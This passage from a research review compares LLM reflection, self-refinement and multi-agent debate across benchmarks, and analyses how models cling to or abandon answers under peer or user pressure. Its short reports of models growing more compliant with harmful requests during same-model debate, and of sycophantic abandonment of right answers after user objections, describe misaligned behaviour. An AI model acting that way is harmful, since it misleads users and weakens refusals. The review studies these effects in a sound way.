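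*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tests both reflection and assigned opposition on Pangu-7B, an open model. Its reflection method is self-refinement with a single revision. The tasks were GSM-Hard (school maths problems with unusually large numbers), ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Method | GSM-Hard | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval |
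|---|---|---|---|
| Single direct answer | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Reflection | 67.8% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| Peer exchange | 62.1% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Assigned opposition with a judge | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| Single answer in thinking mode | 65.9% | 90.0% | 95.7% |

Reflection beat the methods in the last two debate rows, which suggests that a lack of opposition is not the main obstacle. Assigned opposition did worse than a single answer on every task. It was also the most expensive method on ARC-Challenge, where some debate transcripts grew to about 70,000 tokens.

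The gains from reflection may come largely from extra reasoning. In thinking mode, where the model can reason at length before it answers, a single answer nearly matched reflection on GSM-Hard and beat it on HumanEval. When Li and colleagues added reflection to thinking mode, the HumanEval score fell from 95.7% to 91.5%. They tested only one model in this comparison and did not include a vote over repeated samples, so the results rank the ways of revising an answer but don't show whether any of them is worth the extra compute.

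### Tests in which debate ties or wins

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open models and found that a three-round debate between three copies of a model scored almost the same as a vote over nine independent answers. Averaged over two maths tasks, general knowledge and commonsense questions, debate scored 84.4%, the vote 84.8% and a single answer 80.4%. The gap between debate and the vote was significant only on the commonsense questions, where the vote led by 2.3 points.

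Debate looked worse until Ferreira and colleagues fixed a technical fault. Long transcripts sometimes filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, and left no room for a reply. The scoring program counted the empty answers as wrong. Rerunning the affected cases with larger windows cut debate's average deficit from 1.8 points to less than 0.1. The same fault could have made debate look worse in other experiments with long transcripts.

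In the corrected debates, 7.6% of all the debaters' answers changed from wrong to right, and 4.0% changed from right to wrong. The exchange therefore helped overall, but no more than drawing the same number of responses as new samples. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reported a small advantage for debate. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with budgets of up to about 20 times the compute of a chain-of-thought answer. Chain of thought scored 64.3%, a vote over ten answers 68.7%, and four debaters over two rounds 70.0%. Self-refinement scored below chain of thought at every setting. The best result, 71.4%, came from mixture-of-agents, in which several instances write answers, others combine them over several layers, and a last one produces the final answer.

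Debate answered 13 more of the 1,000 questions correctly than the vote did, a lead of 1.3 percentage points, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked the best of several debate settings using the same questions, which tends to exaggerate the winner's score. They argued that the pattern across settings, model sizes and a second benchmark was more convincing than any single comparison.

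Wunderlich and colleagues' measure of compute may also favour debate. They estimated running time, and by their formulas the 70B model takes about twelve times as long to write a token as to read one. Having debaters read each other's answers therefore adds little to the estimated time, whereas a plain token count counts reading and writing equally. *PACE* used a plain token count with a smaller Llama model on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate scored 56.7% with about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 in favour of debate, so it does not rule out an advantage for debate as small as the one Wunderlich and colleagues found.

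Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected results from nine studies of multi-agent systems, including those by Choi, Zhang, Yang, Smit and Wunderlich and their colleagues. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote or another method that used repeated samples. On average, multi-agent systems did worse than competitors that used repeated samples or a matched budget in every study except Wunderlich and colleagues'. The collection isn't a fair sample of research on debate, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

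### Debate among different models

Unlike copies of one model, different models may know different things, and Zhang and colleagues proposed Heter-MAD to exploit this. Each time a debater has to write something, the system randomly chooses which model writes it, in their test either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. The method can be added to an existing debate design without changing its prompts. These are averages over the nine benchmarks:

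| Debate design | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama-3.1-70B only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer exchange | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Mixing the models improved peer exchange by 6.4% (about 4.6 percentage points) over the average of the two single-model debates. In three of the four designs, the mixed debate also beat the debate that used only the better model. Most of the benefit came from questions that only one of the two models could solve.

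Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed debates with the average chain-of-thought score of the two models, which was 72.5%. But a single chain-of-thought answer from GPT-4o-mini uses less compute than a debate and averages 77.0% in their results, slightly above the best mixed debate. They also did not test a vote over answers from both models, which would draw on the same variety of knowledge without any discussion.

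Ferreira and colleagues ran that test with 80 teams of three different models. They compared a three-round debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same models in the same proportions. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, with a 95% interval for the gap of about 0.5 to 1.6 points. A second set of problems gave almost the same result. Team accuracy depended mainly on how strong the members were, ranging from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 93.7% for teams of three strong ones.

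Teams of weaker models sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more on knowledge questions. In those cases, debate beat the best member by an average of 13.5 points, and the vote beat it by 16.4. The variety of models explains the improvement, and discussion slightly reduced it. Debate did better than voting in a few settings. For example, debate among five-member teams drawn from four models, with the weakest included twice, beat a vote over 15 answers by 2.8 points on general knowledge questions.

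Mixing different models can also lower accuracy when one is much stronger than the rest. Yang, Yi and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models debate MATH500 problems, and the debates usually scored below Qwen alone. The weaker models rarely solved a problem that Qwen could not, so they had little to add. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* reports a similar result for mixture-of-agents, where combining several answers from the best model often worked better than combining answers from different models.

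Debates between different models looked more promising when Yang, Yi and colleagues tested responses to harmful requests. When copies of one model debated, they often became more willing to comply as they revised their answers, although less so than a model revising alone. In mixed debates, the final responses usually became about as safe as those of the safest member, and a pairing of Qwen and Llama became safer still. Models that were less safe overall sometimes refused a request that the safest one had accepted, and the safest model then changed its answer. Yang, Yi and colleagues did not compare these debates with a vote, since free-form responses have no obvious majority. The benefit could therefore come from reading another model's refusal or from having more refusals to choose from.

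## Whether models cling to their own first answer

Some models working alone in these experiments hardly ever changed an answer, while others gave up right answers in large numbers. A model that repeats an answer may be attached to it, or may have worked through the question again and reached the same result, as often happens. Telling these apart requires comparing how often a model keeps an answer it can see with how often it reaches the same answer without seeing it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

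### Hiding the first answer

The main test put 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Each question offered two latitudes, and each trial had four steps:

1. The model picks a latitude. The researchers record the choice and the model's confidence in it, which they calculate from the scores it gives to the two options.
2. A second prompt repeats the question. It either shows the model its first answer or has "xx" in its place.
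3. The same prompt reports the advice of another model. The advice agrees with the first answer, contradicts it, or is blank. The prompt also gives the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%.
4. The model makes its final choice, and the researchers again measure its confidence in the option it picked first.

A language model can access an earlier exchange only through the text in its prompt, so replacing its first answer with "xx" removes that answer completely. Kumaran and colleagues invented the adviser, including its answers and accuracy, to fill 36 conditions.

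With blank advice, Gemma never changed its first answer when it could see it. When the answer was hidden, it switched to the other option about 12% of the time, based on the averages Kumaran and colleagues report. GPT-4o, which got a harder version of the questions, switched in 0.7% of cases when it could see its answer and 35.2% when it couldn't. Psychologists call this tendency in people choice-supportive bias, meaning that people see an option more favorably once they have chosen it.

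| Model | Changed answer after contrary advice, first answer hidden | Same, first answer visible | Drop in changes from showing the answer, all advice | Rise in confidence from showing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points | – |

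OpenAI did not give access to o1-preview's option scores, so the model's confidence is unknown. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that contradicted it (33.7%), so it evidently could not use the advice.

These results support the first claim in the opposing-view explanation, that a model reviewing its own answer tends to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues then tested two possible reasons for this and found evidence against both. The first was that the model simply copies whatever answer it is shown. They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's right answer with the wrong one, still presenting it as the model's own. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of the right ones, so it was using the question and not just copying the answer. The second was that text in the prompt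 outweighs knowledge stored in the model. The bias remained when the questions were about the latitudes of invented cities and the prompt contained all the information needed to answer them.

The bias disappeared only when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it couldn't, averaged over all kinds of advice. The advice was the same as before, so the change in attribution explains the difference. This is a problem for the second claim, which blames a lack of opposition, because Gemma became more willing to change an answer without any added argument against it.

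### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same models that held on to their visible answers also overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues measured this against Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. Confidence in B should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

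so B is still the better choice. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes, on average. A shift of that size would take the model in this example down to about 0.37, and it would switch to A. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.10 times as far as it should have. For GPT-4o the two ratios were 2.44 and 1.08, and for Gemma 3 27B they were 3.40 and 1.26.

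Gemma 3 12B changed answers even when the advice carried no information. On a two-option question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than chance, so a Bayesian would ignore it. Given such advice, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 0.77. With advisers of 60% and 70% accuracy, a Bayesian would switch only when its own confidence was below 0.60 and 0.70, respectively, while Gemma's cut-offs were 0.92 and 0.96.

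In a debate, a model usually sees its own answer and the objection together, so the two biases work in opposite directions. In Gemma 3 27B they almost cancelled out, and its final confidence was on average within 0.01 of the Bayesian value. GPT-4o's final confidence was 0.25 too low. Its first answers were right 77.9% of the time, and when it could see its answer and was contradicted, it abandoned that answer 83.8% of the time. If it abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate, its accuracy would have dropped to about 31%. The real drop was probably smaller, because the models more readily abandoned answers they had little confidence in.

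The made-up adviser contradicted right and wrong answers alike, as does the negative debater in Liang and colleagues' protocol. Models' oversensitivity to contradiction makes such opposition more damaging, which counts against the claim that a contrary view improves accuracy. The same oversensitivity would help if the critic objected mainly to wrong answers.

Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to defer to other people's opinions. But deference alone would not explain why agreement has so little effect, or why seeing its own answer makes a model less likely to change it. The pattern also extends beyond questions about latitude. A statistical model of these biases, fitted to Gemma's answers on four-option factual questions, closely predicted Gemma's choices and confidence on school maths.

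### The same error in a model's reply and in a user's message

The latitude experiment measured whether models changed their answers, which can be good or bad. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured correction directly by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model's reply already contains "The answer is 3." The model can stop or keep writing. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. Neither version includes an objection, and in the second the user, if anything, seems to endorse the wrong answer.

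Tsui ran 14 open models without special reasoning training on trivial questions, on GSM8K solutions with a planted mistake, and on solutions to harder maths problems in which a language model had made real mistakes. These are the average shares of cases in which the models reached the right answer:

| Where the error is | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
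| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own reply, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Own reply, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the self-correction blind spot and defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model.

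Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, more than adding "But" or "However", even though those words signal a contrast. "Wait" gives no reason to doubt the answer and no alternative to it, so for errors of this kind the model can already produce the objection itself and only needs a cue to look for it.

Tsui traced the missing cue to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined, at least three quarters of the examples contain no word such as "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example has between 30 and 170 such words. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though hardly any of the examples were about maths. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

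Tsui also changed the model's internal state directly. The average difference between a model's activations (its internal numerical values) in the two versions gives a direction that encodes whether the error is in the user's turn or the model's. Pushing Llama's activations towards the user's side, with the prompt unchanged, raised the share of school-maths errors planted in its own turn that it corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%. The model corrected 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so the direction explains only part of the gap. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

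This result doesn't show that self-refinement is fixed, for two reasons. First, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment can't measure how often models change right answers to wrong ones. A model that rechecks everything after "Wait" might do this, as GPT-3.5 did when Huang and colleagues asked it to look for problems. Second, the planted errors are easier to catch than the ones models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own output and showed them to the same models in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may lack the knowledge to fix the rest, whoever seems to have made them.

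### Finding an error and fixing it

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested directly whether models fail to detect their errors or fail to correct them. They first compared revision, where a model saw its first answer and could keep or change it, with answering the same question again from scratch. In the main task, which had 709 maths items, the model chose which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer.

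In another test, the researchers told the model whether its first answer was right but didn't reveal the correct answer. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed randomly among the other three options would fix 33.3% of its errors.

| Model | Answered afresh | Revised first answer | Errors fixed when told "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.7% | 76.2% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 73.8% | 74.2% | 17.1% |
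| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 79.2% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7% | 95.4% | 41.3% |

Only Claude's two-point loss from revising was statistically significant. On questions about the order of events, Claude gained 1.8 points, the only significant gain from revision in the study. Newer models did no better. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on the maths items after revision. Non-expert human annotators improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on the same task, so the items left room for improvement.

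The models detected many of their errors, revising wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their revisions were seldom correct. Even when told for certain that an answer was wrong, Llama and Mistral did worse than guessing, and GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Being told whether their answers were right still raised every model's accuracy, by 1.1 to 7.4 points over unaided revision. Much of that gain came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time when told those answers were right.

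When the models rated film reviews from 1 to 10, noticing errors was the weaker step. They revised bad ratings hardly more often than good ones, and revision increased the average squared error of all five models by 8% to 29%. The instruction to agree or disagree with the earlier rating caused part of this. When the prompt asked for changes only where the model found a specific error, the models revised much less and lost less accuracy.

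In these experiments, the second prompt always presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, even when the model was revising its own. That label should have removed the choice-supportive bias seen in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, yet revision still didn't help. The models also changed other models' answers more often than their own. Since both carried the same label, attachment to a choice they knew was theirs can't explain the difference. More likely, a model accepts its own answer because it would give the same answer again, however that answer is labeled.

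Tao and colleagues explain the failure with a general argument that a model rereading its own answer receives no new information and so cannot become less uncertain about the right one. This argument is too broad, because more work can help even without new information. The right answer to a maths problem already follows from the question, but the model still has to derive it. More work helped Claude Haiku 4.5 in this way on satisfiability problems.

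Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, got large gains by changing what the model does between attempts. In their method, Self-Thought, the model doesn't criticise its answer. It writes out the problem's variables, its constraints and the general type of problem, and then solves it again. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o-mini's first answers were right 38.8% of the time. These are the results after one revision, with the shares that Wan and colleagues report converted into rescue and damage rates:

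| Method | Rescue rate | Damage rate | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 18% | 63% | 25.5% |
| Self-Thought | 83% | 5% | 87.8% |

With Self-Refine, the model abandoned most of its right answers rather than clinging to them. It also fixed most of its wrong answers when using Self-Thought, without being shown an opposing view. That gain may come from the model solving the problem better the second time, with little influence from its first answer. The gain was much smaller for stronger models. Averaged over five tasks, Self-Thought raised GPT-4o-mini from 30% to 54% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%.

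### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long train of thought before their final answer, and they often check their work partway through. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 early in that reasoning and let the model continue. On school maths, three smaller models trained on R1's output openly corrected the slip in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, the written reasoning ended on a wrong result but the final answer was right, so the models had somehow detected the error without mentioning it. This still happened when the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning, which means the models weren't simply solving the problem again from scratch.

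Models rarely recovered when the errors were their own. When a model's unaltered reasoning on these problems went wrong, its final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time, based on the counts Phan and colleagues report. That is close to the range Tsui found for natural errors in a quite different setup. A planted error is easy to spot because it contradicts what the model would have computed itself. The same model tends to accept a natural error on a second look, since that error is what it computed in the first place.

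Longer reflection can also do harm. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in a reasoning text with the alternatives the model tried afterwards. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and left out cases where both the first and the later solutions were right. In the remaining cases, every model's later solutions turned right answers wrong more often than they turned wrong answers right. The rates were 13.0% to 18.8% against 4.3% to 7.1% on AIME, and 14.1% to 21.2% against 0.9% to 3.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Reflection is also poorly targeted, since *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that reasoning models reflect more on easy maths problems than on hard ones.

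Jiang and colleagues then inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to alert it to an early error. When the message came during the model's first solution, the model properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. When it came during a later solution, the model did so less than 5% of the time. It reworded the text but kept the faulty logic in 64.2% of these later cases, and rejected or ignored the message in 31.1%. Once the model had finished a solution, it nearly always kept the error even when given a correct contrary view.

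## The same questions answered with and without peers

Kumaran and colleagues showed how strongly a model reacts when an invented adviser contradicts it. In a real debate, a model also changes some answers just because it gets the same question twice. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these two effects by giving the same model instances one second round with peers and one without.

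### One first round, three second rounds

Five instances of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro on their own, and 75.1% of their answers were right. They disagreed on 1,040 questions. Only these went on to the second round, which gave 5,200 cases, each made up of one instance and one question. Every instance answered again under three separate conditions:

- With no peers, the prompt repeated the question and the instance's own first answer.
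- With answers only, the prompt also listed the four peers' answers.
- With full reasoning, it also included the peers' reasoning, as in ordinary peer exchange.

All three prompts asked the instance to reconsider the question. None mentioned a majority or indicated how reliable the peers were.

Copies of one model disagreed even though they ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. In theory, the same prompt should always produce the same output at this setting, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) explains, but commercial services don't guarantee this. In a small test described in *The Great Pretender* (2026), repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

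### Changes that needed no peers

The instances changed 36.98% of their answers with no peers, 46.85% after seeing the peers' answers and 50.56% after also reading their reasoning. To isolate the peers' influence, Hao and colleagues set aside the 1,923 cases in which an instance changed its answer with no peers, which left 3,277 stable cases. In 960 of these (29.3%), the instance adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. Over all 5,200 cases, instances adopted a peer's answer 2,141 times, so setting aside the unstable cases removed more than half of the changes that would otherwise have looked like peer influence.

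Even 960 may be too many, because one call isn't enough to establish that an answer is stable. An instance with a 30% chance of changing its answer on any call has a 70% chance of keeping it in the call without peers, and could then change it at random in the call with them. Since the peers are copies of the same model, a random change will often match a peer's answer. The gap between the two overall rates, 9.87 points or about 513 cases, isn't inflated by these random changes, but it is too low if peers also stop some instances from changing. That seems to happen with Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74.07% of its answers without peers and only 47.83% when it could see theirs.

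The wording of the request matters too. On GPQA-Diamond, Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o 594 of its own first answers without any peers' answers. It changed 8.8% of them when the prompt neutrally asked it to answer again and 16.7% when the prompt asked it to reconsider. Separate calls that couldn't see an earlier answer disagreed with each other 22.4% of the time, so seeing its own answer probably made the model less likely to change it, as Kumaran and colleagues found. These rates are lower than those in the main experiment partly because this test included questions on which all the instances had agreed.

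Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found a similar pattern with seven different models judging whether computer programs were correct. On 280 programs, the judges' first verdicts were unanimous 43.2% of the time. A second look with no peers raised this to 83.6%, which is 79.6% of the rise that a full round of debate produced. Showing the judges their peers' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of that rise, and full debate added another 4.3 percentage points of unanimity. The judges changed roughly 10% to 12% of their verdicts in every condition, and peers mainly affected the direction of the changes. When Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones in a related test, 89.5% of the changes still went towards the majority shown. The 280 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program for which a judge gave an unreadable reply, and the dropped programs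 were often the disputed ones.

### Right and wrong adoptions

Of the 960 adoptions, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 replaced the right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The stable cases began with 1,811 wrong answers and 1,466 right ones, so the rescue rate was 19.3% and the damage rate 20.1%. The damage rate was slightly higher, so accuracy rose only because most of the stable answers were wrong to begin with. The net gain was 54 correct answers, or 1.6 percentage points.

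An instance can't adopt a right answer that no peer has given. In 891 of the 1,811 cases where an instance was wrong (49.2%), none of its four peers was right, and a majority of them were right in only 205. Where at least one peer was right, instances corrected 37.9% of their wrong answers.

That rate isn't directly comparable with the damage rate, because instances with right answers usually had more peers who agreed with them. The next table therefore groups the stable cases by how many of the four peers shared the instance's first answer. The correction figures include only cases where at least one peer was right.

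| Peers sharing the instance's answer | Right answers lost, answers only | Wrong answers corrected, answers only | Right answers lost, full reasoning | Wrong answers corrected, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

If instances with right and wrong answers had the same mix of peer support, they would lose about 24% of their right answers and correct about 33% of their wrong ones in the answers-only condition. GPT-4o's choices therefore depended on more than the number of peers backing each answer. When three peers backed its answer and one disagreed, GPT-4o followed the lone peer 18.9% of the time if that peer was right and GPT-4o was wrong, but only 6.3% of the time if the peer was wrong and GPT-4o was right.

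When only one instance had the right answer, it usually gave that answer up, and it did so in 95.9% of 98 cases after reading the others' reasoning. In maths debates, by contrast, Yang, Yi and colleagues had found that a lone right answer won 64% of the time. This may be because a correct maths solution is easier to recognise than a correct answer to a law or health question. Smaller models also tend to lose more from wrong peers than they gain from right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), unanimous wrong peers raised the damage rate of four small models by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised their rescue rate by 18.8.

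Among the stable cases, reading the peers' reasoning raised corrections from 349 to 445 and losses of right answers from 295 to 380, so the net gain grew by only 11 answers. In 487 cases, an instance kept its answer when it saw only the peers' answers but changed it after reading their reasoning. It went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

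### The number of right peers

In these debates, the number of right peers also depends on how hard the question is. To separate the effect of the peers' answers from that of difficulty, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which an instance had given a wrong answer and kept that answer when reconsidering without peers. They asked each question four times, changing only the answers that four peers appeared to give, without any reasoning.

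| Right peers, out of four | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

When no peer was right, three peers gave the same wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong answer. Changing the fourth peer's answer to the right one added 8.4 points. Making a second peer right added another 47.2 points and left the wrong peers without a majority.

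In the first two conditions, all four peers contradicted the GPT-4o instance, but most or all of them were wrong, and the instance seldom reached the right answer. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model mainly needs an opposing view. The test is limited because the peers gave only an answer letter, so the instance had no argument to check.

### How individual gains disappear in a vote

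Peers improved the accuracy of individual answers. On 60 GPQA-Diamond questions on which the instances disagreed, 32.3% of first answers were right. Accuracy rose to 33.7% when instances reconsidered without peers, to 40.7% when they saw peers' answers, and to 39.3% when they also read peers' reasoning.

But a debate normally returns one answer for the group. On all 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, majority votes after the no-peer round and after the full-reasoning round both scored 77.35%. Switching from the no-peer vote to the full-reasoning vote corrected 107 group answers and made 107 correct ones wrong. Full reasoning used 57% more tokens in total, counting the first round that both methods shared.

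An invented example with three questions shows how individuals can improve without helping the group:

| Question | Right answers without peers | Right answers with peers | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None, already right |
| Second | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Wrong to right |
| Third | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Right to wrong |

The number of right answers rises from 8 to 10 out of 15, but the group still answers only two of the three questions correctly by vote. When the last dissenters switch to the majority's right answer, the individual score improves, but the group score stays the same because the vote was already correct on that question.

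With 107 changes in each direction, the tie has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points over the full set, so the experiment is unlikely to have missed a large effect of peer reasoning on the vote. This agrees with Choi and colleagues' finding that most of debate's benefit comes from voting, although here both votes followed a second attempt at the question.

### Other questions and other models

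The high rates of change come from questions on which the instances already disagreed, where a model is least sure. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o 14,055 cases in which it had first answered correctly, whether or not its copies had agreed. Three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in only 5.05% of cases. On the disputed questions, instances with one peer on their side had abandoned 41.6% of their stable right answers. Part of the difference may be because the scripted wrong answers were less convincing than those the copies had produced.

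Hao and colleagues also ran the main experiment on two other models:

| Model | Disputed questions | Answers changed with no peers | Stable cases that adopted a peer's answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 36.98% | 960 of 3,277 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.91% | 136 of 621 | 40 | 39 | 57 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.07% | 169 of 437 | 39 | 37 | 93 |

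The share of answers that change spontaneously varies too much between models for GPT-4o's 37% to serve as a general adjustment, so experimenters have to measure it for each model and prompt. Corrections slightly outnumbered losses in all three models, but the counts for DeepSeek and Qwen are too small to rule out chance.

GPT-4o is also an older model. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, applied a similar control to eleven newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with objections from a user instead of peers. They replayed each conversation with and without the objection and counted only the difference. When the user stated the opposite opinion on arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones,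 by 51.1 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily, by 16.5 points. Sonnet usually redid the calculation before changing its answer, while Haiku made most of its changes without written working.

The main experiment used one round among copies of the same model, so it can't show whether later rounds would undo the damage or add to it. It also used only multiple-choice questions, where an instance can copy a peer's answer letter without being able to justify it.

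### A wrong answer with and without an argument

A further experiment tested whether GPT-4o responds to the content of a peer's argument or just to the presence of one. Hao and colleagues built 500 cases from 100 questions on which instances had earlier dropped a right answer after reading peers' reasoning. The prompt gave the right answer as the model's own previous answer, and a single peer then argued for a wrong one in one of four ways. The peer gave the answer alone, asserted that it was correct, added general text that didn't address the question, or offered a plausible but false argument about the question itself. These are the shares of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer:

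| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and general text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The false argument was the most persuasive for all three models. The general text had no consistent effect: compared with the wrong answer alone, it made GPT-4o more likely to adopt that answer, made DeepSeek less likely to and barely affected Qwen. In a second version with different materials, the general text changed GPT-4o's rate of adopting the wrong answer by only two points compared with the answer alone, while the false argument added another 12.2 points. The false arguments were about 100 tokens longer than the general text, so length may explain part of their effect.

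GPT-4o's overall level is a poor guide to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which it had already proved easy to mislead. In 193 of the 500 cases, the peer's wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had first given, contrary to what the prompt said. Still, in the second version GPT-4o chose that wrong answer only 8.2% of the time with no peer, but 63.6% of the time when a peer gave the answer alone.

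### Telling instances to resist their peers

If the harm occurs because instances give in too easily, a prompt that asks for more independence might prevent it. Hao and colleagues told instances to change an answer only if they could name a concrete reason it was wrong, not merely because others disagreed.

They first tried this on stable cases in which the first answer was right. Among the 20% of these cases that a statistical model rated most at risk, the share of right answers lost fell from 52.7% to 39.1%. Picking the cases required an answer key, and because every first answer was right, keeping it could only help.

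The second trial did not use the answer key. Hao and colleagues used information from the first round, such as the model's confidence and the peers' votes, to predict which of the 5,200 cases would end in adoption. They gave the instruction in the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk. In that group, harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 points, helpful ones by 2.1, and changes from one wrong answer to another by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points (95% interval −3.5 to +2.0), so the instruction had no detectable benefit.

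The prediction was good at identifying which instances would change their answers, but much less accurate at identifying which would change for the worse. It ranked a case that ended in adoption above one that didn't about 80% of the time, but the figure was only 66% for harmful adoptions. Guessing would give 50% for either. The instances' stated confidence was little help because it was almost as high for wrong first answers, averaging 97.2 out of 100, as for right ones, averaging 99.5.

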